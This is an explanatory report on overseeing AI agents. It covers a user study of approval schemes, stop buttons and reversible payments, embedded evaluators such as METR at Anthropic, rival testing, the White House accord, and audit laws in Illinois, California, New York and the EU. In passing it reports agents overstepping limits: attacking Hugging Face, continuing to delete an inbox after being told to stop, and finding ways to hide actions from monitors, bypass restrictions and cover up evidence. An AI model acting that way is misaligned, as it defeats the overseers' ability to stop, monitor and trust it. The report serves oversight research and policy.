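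One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model screened the actions first and asked the user about only some of them. People in the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Total time per person |
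|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI screens first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Even the most successful group let through about 40% of the overreach. Its members spent roughly eight seconds on each action, which was enough time to read a short description but hardly enough to compare it with the day's instructions.

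The middle group's result is better evidence about human supervisors, because the AI screen referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with only three of the required ones. Users should have refused seven of these ten requests, yet they approved 46% of the overreach. In the earlier example of a million agent sessions, the monitors passed 77 of 100 harmful sessions to human reviewers. If the reviewers wrongly cleared 46% of those 77, the company would act on only about 42. Trained security staff with more time would probably do better than volunteers in an 11-minute study.

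Some of the approvals may not have been errors. The participants risked no money or data of their own, and an action can go beyond the instructions and still be welcome. In the group asked to review every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete the timesheet, which is harder to explain as a helpful extra.

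The standing-rules group did worst, though Yan is cautious about the reasons. Late recruits were all put in this group instead of being assigned at random. The group let through more overreach than the AI-screened group, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that approved everything was statistically significant.

People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those who blocked the least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) helps describe this mismatch by separating perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the fault). The researchers measured all three by giving people programming tasks in which the agent's work contained an obvious defect, a hidden one or none. A company could test its own supervisors in the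 same way, by planting errors and counting how many they catch, which would tell it much more than asking them whether they feel in control.

Supervisors may also get worse at their job over time. Gaube and colleagues point to research showing that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that those who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to correct it. A productivity target that rewards quick acceptance makes both problems worse.

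### Why a stop button may come too late

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A model may misread, lose track of or fail to follow an instruction, so an off switch has to work whether or not the model follows instructions, for example by ending the program or cancelling the model's passwords. OpenAI's control room, which stops a model's output through the systems that run the model, is a switch of this kind.

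A working off switch still needs someone or something to trigger it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic switch requires its designers to foresee the events that should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Rollback, meaning a return to an earlier state, requires that a safe earlier state exists and that there is a way back to it.

The payment agent shows both difficulties. The firm has given it a switch that trips if the agent pays an unknown account or sends more than £5,000 at once. At 9:00 one morning, the agent misreads a file and starts paying invoices that the firm settled last month. It pays two a minute, at £1,000 each, and emails each supplier to say that the money is on its way. The switch does not trip, because the accounts are all known and each payment is below the limit. At 9:20 a puzzled supplier phones and the manager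 presses stop, but the agent has already paid 40 invoices.

| What the agent has done | What the manager can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Entered 40 payments in the firm's accounts | Restore the 9:00 backup | Accounts that omit money the firm has really sent |
| Placed 25 payments in the bank's queue | Cancel them | Suppliers who expect the money |
| Completed 15 payments | Ask the suppliers to return £15,000 | A loss if any of them refuse |
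| Sent 40 emails | Send corrections | Anything the suppliers did after reading the first email |

The stop button prevents a forty-first payment but doesn't recover the first 40. Restoring the backup might do harm, because it would erase the list of payments that the manager needs to recover the money. If she then restarted the agent, it would probably make the same mistake, since the misleading file would still be there. She needs to take new actions to make up for the old ones, and several of these depend on other people's cooperation. Honest suppliers will probably return the money or credit it toward the next order, but a fraudster would have moved it by 9:20.

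Stopping a system can also be dangerous. A user who switches off automated insulin delivery has to take over the dosing at once. Gaube and colleagues explain that many air traffic control centres keep a backup system with just enough functions to land every plane, because controllers cannot pause aircraft in flight. In both cases, engineers had to design the safe state in advance.

### Narrow permissions, delays and reversible actions

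The firm could have prepared for the mistake too. Suppose its bank had held each of the agent's payments for an hour, and the agent had kept its emails as drafts and its accounting entries provisional until the money left. At 9:20 the manager could have cancelled all 40 payments, deleted the drafts and rejected the entries before any money left or any supplier received a false message. The designers would not have had to foresee this error, because the hold would have applied to every payment.

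An hour's delay does the firm almost no harm if its invoices are due in 30 days, but it helps only if somebody discovers the error within the hour. Here a supplier phoned because of an email that the new arrangement would have held back, so the manager would also have to check the queue herself.

Approving each payment would take the manager far more time. If a proper check takes two minutes, 40 payments take her 80 minutes, while the agent alone needs 20. This would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using. If the firm limits the agent to known suppliers and ordinary amounts, and the manager approves only the four of the 40 payments outside those limits, she needs eight minutes. But the duplicate payments were all within the limits, so the firm would still need the hold.

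Yan's experiment suggests that a permission rule protects users best when it decides the outcome in advance. In the standing-rules group, "never" rules covered 31 attempts at overreach and blocked them all. "Ask" rules sent 199 attempts to users, who refused only 66 (33%). Yet people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for just 16. Their reluctance to choose "never" is understandable, because a ban on all spending would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride they wanted. A useful ban therefore has to be narrower than "spending money".

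Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by what they do. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced the share wrongly allowed to 11%, but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%, including tools the program unnecessarily asked the user about. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A firm whose agent uses only five tools can avoid the problem by having a person classify them.

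Some work cannot wait for an hour's hold or a manager's approval. An agent that defends a computer network may have only seconds to stop an intruder. The company can still let it take actions that staff can easily undo, such as disconnecting a computer, but require a person's approval before it wipes one. A false alarm might then leave an employee offline for a while, but it would not erase her files.

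## Outside evaluators and rival companies as reviewers

A firm that uses an AI agent can limit the agent's permissions and delay its payments, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model or whether the developer's monitors were running. The developer knows, but has commercial reasons to report good news. In 2026 several people in the industry proposed voluntary checks by rival companies, auditors, an industry body and outside evaluators working inside the AI companies.

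### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can catch up. He wrote that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have done far more damage if they had been more capable.

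Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so. Amodei therefore proposed, as a first step, that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Amodei asked governments to require it of competitors.

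Suppose a company writes in its risk report that monitors read the work of every agent. An evaluator who receives only the report and the finished model can test the model but must trust the company about the monitors. An embedded evaluator can check in the settings of last night's tests whether the monitors were on. OpenAI's monitors were not active in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an embedded evaluator might have noticed. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

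Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less interested in outside checks. He said companies should not release products unless they are confident the products are safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. His rule would not have prevented the July attack, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

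Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the state. A bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and their agency can order it to change course. An AI company, by contrast, chooses its embedded evaluators. If they object to a training run, they can tell the managers and, where their agreement allows, the public, but the company decides whether to continue.

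### Who pays the evaluators

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes assessing models' alignment, testing their safeguards and trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

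Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it would prefer funding from a common pool or from governments in the long run. The deal is not exclusive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can do the same work for other developers.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that their minimum conditions were that no leading AI company own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator accept no payment that depends on its findings.

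Accenture probably fails the condition about other business. It helps companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A damaging report on Claude would make those services harder to sell. A fixed fee formally meets the condition about payment because it does not depend on any one finding, but an evaluator that hopes to renew its contract still has a reason to soften its report. Auditors have the same problem, because the companies they audit pay them.

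METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It relies on donations and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

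Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. She has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. A rule against anyone who has worked at an AI company would exclude many of the people who know what to check. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight.

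### METR inside Anthropic

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

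UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed text. At the time, METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

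METR's method for assessing a company, dated 14 October, starts with a survey of the misbehaviour already on record and then tests whether that record understates the risk. An invented company shows why the test matters. Over six months its monitors have recorded 40 cases of agents using credentials without permission. The evaluators read the transcripts to find out what the agents were trying to do and how much harm they could have done. They then plant 100 artificial cases, of which the monitors catch 60, and discover that the monitors cover only 80% of the agents' work. If the real cases resemble the planted ones, and the unmonitored work resembles the rest, the true number is about

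40 ÷ (0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 83

The company has therefore recorded fewer than half of the cases. Even 83 may be too low, because the unmonitored work may be the riskiest. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored agents least in tests that asked them to hack. Agents may also alter the record. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

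The survey requires complete transcripts, incident reports and conversations with the staff who investigated the incidents. The test also requires the monitors' code and settings, and permission to attack the monitors. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model cannot carry out the survey or the test.

Six people may still be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and wanted it to grow as the models became more capable. AI can read transcripts for the team, as it did for METR after the Hugging Face attack, but METR found that the AI made errors. A small team can find serious faults in what it examines but is much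 less able to establish that the rest is safe.

### What the first reviews found

METR has not yet published anything from its embedded team, but it has reported on two earlier reviews with unusual access. METR could tell the public much more about one than the other.

| | Pilot at OpenAI | Review of Anthropic's research | Embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 July to 11 August | Mid-August to late October | From October |
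| Reviewers | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | METR researchers | Six METR employees |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Internal data and interviews with staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Publication | Broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Report with many redactions by Anthropic | No approval needed, redactions only in set categories |

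At OpenAI, the two researchers worked under escort, on computers that never left the premises. CNA reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed every fault affecting the safeguards in use, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar test of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. One or two people found these faults in three weeks, so a longer search would probably find more.

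The second review measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead. In informal polls and interviews, which are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as they would be without AI.

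Three of the models behind these findings finished training between July and October, and Anthropic had not released them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. Evaluators without inside access would therefore have missed the strongest evidence.

But readers of the report cannot check much of that evidence. METR said that Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could also help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible,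 but they have very different implications for the public, and an outsider cannot tell which one explains a given redaction. METR's right to dispute redactions in its embedded work should help.

The review also led to a disagreement about what Anthropic's rules require. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about her colleagues' report as a reader, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. McCandlish, replying to the report as a whole, said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against that policy. Because Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides whether it has reached it, METR can make a mistaken or convenient decision embarrassing but cannot overrule it.

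AI companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Still, an evaluator that works inside several AI companies is an attractive target, because a thief could learn about all of them by breaking into one small organisation.

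### Rivals as testers

In his July interview with The Economist, and again in September, Musk proposed that rival companies, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to test each other's models before release. The government would step in if a developer ignored serious warnings. This would be an outside check on developers, unlike the brain layer he suggested in 2016.

Rivals have much that METR lacks, including large numbers of people who build such models, enough computing power for long tests, and strong models of their own to help. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its safety tests on the other's models. But those models were already on sale, so a warning could not have delayed their launch.

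A company testing a competitor's model before launch might exaggerate a problem to delay the release, or keep quiet about a real one because the competitor will soon be testing its model. Suppose companies submit 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious flaw. An honest tester reports 80 of the flaws and raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 sound models. A tester that wants to delay its competitors reports the same 80 flaws but raises false alarms on 270 sound models. A tester that wants to spare them reports only 20 flaws and raises no false alarms.

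| Tester | Warnings | Share of warnings that are correct | Flawed models among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 125 | 64% | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| Delays competitors | 350 | 23% | 20 of 650 (3.1%) |
| Spares competitors | 20 | 100% | 80 of 980 (8.2%) |

A government could deal with the exaggerated warnings by demanding evidence, such as transcripts and instructions for repeating the test. A false warning might then delay the developer by only a few days. Silence is harder to deal with because there is nothing to check. In the example, 10% of all models have a flaw, and so do 8.2% of those that the lenient tester passes, so its approval is very weak evidence that a model has no flaw.

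Several companies could test the same model, so that one company's silence about a flaw would stand out if another reported it. A larger group would also make it harder for companies to tacitly agree to overlook each other's flaws. This is probably the best argument for Musk's idea of including Chinese companies, which have less reason than American ones to protect an American competitor.

Including them would make secrecy harder, though. A tester could collect a new model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Amodei wants stronger protection against unauthorised distillation and limits on sales of advanced chips to China, so he would be unlikely to welcome giving a Chinese competitor early access to Claude. A developer could keep the tests on its own computers, limit the number of questions and hide the chain of thought, but hiding the chain of thought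 would remove some of the best evidence of what the model was planning.

A week or two is also short, given that METR and Redwood spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system alone. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and rivals who see only the finished model learn little about how its developer trained or used it. Their review would also come too late to prevent harm during development. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework because models can be dangerous before their public release. Musk seems to regard release as the main point of control. He responded to Amodei's essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

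Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States and the European Union, competitors generally may not agree to delay their products, and sharing launch plans can be illegal if it helps them coordinate. A developer that decides on its own to postpone a release after a warning takes less legal risk than a group of companies that agree to the delay. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Musk's proposal might therefore need a government to approve its rules at the start, before anyone ignored a warning. The government would also need legal power to stop a release. If a Chinese company had issued the warning about an American model, officials would have to judge the company's motives as well as its evidence.

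The American nuclear industry offers a partial precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. Those companies mostly served different regions, so they had little to gain from delaying one another, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide. The nuclear companies also operated under a government regulator that could shut a plant down.

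Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body. It could employ its own testers, give every company the same tests and keep each company's secrets from the others. Competitors would then have less opportunity to delay each other. But the companies would still lead the body that judged them, which conflicts with the September letter's condition that they should not govern their evaluators.

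American stockbrokers have a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its members pay for it, but it can fine them or expel them from the business. These penalties work because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency oversees FINRA. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a company that disliked its findings could leave and keep releasing models.

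### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control each company agreed to set up.

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways |
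| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

The accord covers training as well as release, so in principle an auditor could have examined the evaluations that led to the July attack. But the auditor has the narrow task of assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A monitoring system that misses 23 of every 100 harmful sessions may be working as its designers intended. An auditor could confirm this without asking whether that miss rate is acceptable, or whether the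 company should train a more capable model.

The accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The clause on auditors requires them to be independent but does not specify how much other business they may have with the company. Their reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires publication. If an auditor objects, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the committee disagrees or delays, the accord provides no further step for the auditor to take.

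The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Existing law could give it a little force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company over false statements. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, so falsely claiming to have passed an independent audit could have been expensive. These laws would do little against a company that commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately. The government could also make compliance a condition of its contracts, which would matter most to companies that sell a lot to it.

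Voluntary practices can also spread through competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match the embedded evaluators fits this account, although OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack.

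Amodei accepts that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence of this kind but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's practices are inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all, a question that applies equally to the accord.

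The accord had little to do with the main developments in outside review that followed it. The pilot at OpenAI had ended seven weeks before the signing, and METR began its review of Anthropic's research in August. METR's employees began working inside Anthropic in October, but Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in September. The reviews that METR published between the signing and 5 November all concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta had taken part in a broader METR risk assessment in 2026, but that is much less than having evaluators work inside the company.

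The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. By the end of November, Amodei wanted legislation to cover embedded evaluators as well as testing and audits, so that companies could no longer avoid outside review by declining to volunteer.

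## Auditors and regulators required by law

A company that volunteers for outside review can usually withdraw. A law can make review a condition of doing business, but it has to specify which companies it covers, what they must disclose or test, who checks them and the penalty for violations. American states and the European Union have made different choices, especially about who does the checking, which some leave to private auditors and others to public officials.

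### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a mixture of the two. They wanted private companies to compete to find ways to regulate AI, because public agencies struggle to keep up with the technology.

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them.
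2. Each AI developer must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services, but may switch to another.
3. The regulator translates the outcomes into technical requirements and makes sure that its customers meet them.
4. The government tests the regulators' results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of one that fails.

An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), gives the example of drones with facial recognition. A private regulator might require developers to install particular security features so that criminals cannot find out how the models work. The government would only need to know whether the drones stayed secure, not which features are best.

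A developer has a reason to choose the cheapest and most lenient regulator. It may also prefer one that finds a less burdensome way to reach the same outcome, and Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on this basis. They argue that regulators would not compete by lowering standards, because they would lose their licences if they missed the government's targets.

A regulator with five large developers as customers could lose a fifth of its income if one leaves, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The government can punish a lenient regulator, but it may hesitate if no other regulator has the staff to take over the work.

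The plan also depends on outcomes that the government can measure. *Regulatory Markets* suggests that a government could set targets for consumers' access to credit, which banks' records would show. Disasters caused by AI are much harder to use as a target because they should be very rare. If a group of models runs for n model-years without a disaster, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

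3 ÷ n disasters per model-year

A regulator would need about 3,000 model-years without a disaster to show that the rate of disasters is below one per 1,000 model-years. With ten models, that would take 300 years. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator by more frequent events, such as near misses, or by measures such as the share of planted violations that a company's monitors catch. A regulator could then satisfy the government by improving those numbers without making a disaster less likely.

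### Rewarding vigilance

*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to examine how a government should reward private regulators. Paying them only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire if developers adjust to the regulator they have, because developers will behave well under a careful regulator, which then finds no violations and earns no money. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

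In a hypothetical case, a careful inspection costs a regulator $2 million and a superficial one costs $0.5 million. The developer behaves safely if it expects a careful inspection. Otherwise it cuts corners, and a superficial inspection misses this. The reward is $5 million.

| Rule for the reward | Careful regulator | Superficial regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for each violation caught | Loses $2 million | Loses $0.5 million |
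| Paid unless the government discovers a missed violation | Gains $3 million | Loses $0.5 million if the government discovers it, gains $4.5 million if not |

Under the first rule, the superficial regulator does better. Under the second, the result depends on q, the chance that the government discovers what the regulator missed. Careful inspection pays better if

3 > 5 × (1 − q) − 0.5

which requires q to be above 0.3. The government can therefore delegate most of the inspecting, but it still needs enough expertise to find nearly a third of the violations that its private regulators overlook.

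### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois has adopted one important part of a regulatory market, though no state has created a full one. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with earlier ones that relied mainly on what developers disclosed about themselves.

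The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. The audit duty applies only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

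From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident.

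The company must also hire an outside auditor every year from that date, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

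The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework. This is useful, but the result depends heavily on how the framework is worded. If a company's monitors read 80% of its agents' work but its framework promises 95%, the auditor should report a violation, and the attorney general can seek a fine. If the framework promises only "appropriate" monitoring, the same company may well pass. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. The ban on false or misleading statements does little to prevent this, because a vague promise need not be false.

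Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the definition is limited to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. One clause also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar attack would probably count only under that clause. A lawyer could argue that the agents had not deceived OpenAI, so the clause did not apply.

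The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and the law gives injured people no new right to sue.

### California's rules for auditors

California has gone further than Illinois in regulating auditors, but its two new laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom approved both laws on 9 September 2026.

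SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants will propose their own tests and methods, much as Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would. The agency can withdraw recognition for conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or misleading reports. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write the standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law has no such commission.

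Another provision gives developers a modest incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit does not settle the case.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct these audits without joining a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not review a system it helped to design, or accept an audit if a financial, business or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accounting firms can follow their profession's independence standards instead. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would get closer scrutiny under AB 1405's independence rule than under Illinois's ban on financial interests.

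The auditor must also state in its report what it could not examine and where it lacked access. This matters because a clean report means little if the auditor never saw the monitoring system. But registration does not test an auditor's competence, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on it.

Lawmakers weakened a rule against auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft would have banned this for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bans the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward may still avoid upsetting it.

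### New York's public office

New York's RAISE Act originally required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the act became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office called DIGIT, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer the law at the developers' expense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers the amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53, California's existing law on frontier models.

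The act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as Illinois. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes. The public can also report suspected incidents.

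New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. It also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. These institutions could give New York some of the expertise that Illinois leaves to private auditors, but they are too new to have a record.

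Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the act's maximum fines fell by 90% during negotiations. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the strongest powers to a public body. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

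The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, though models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents and interview a company. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

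| Law | Who has duties | Who checks | Start | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, with audits for large ones | Private auditor, attorney general | 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | State office, attorney general | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
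| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking recognition | State agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors checking compliance with state law | State agency | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | European Commission | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal of the model |

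For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the highest fine for one violation in Illinois or New York is $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, 200 times as much. The company might reasonably treat the smaller fine as a business expense, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could drive customers away.

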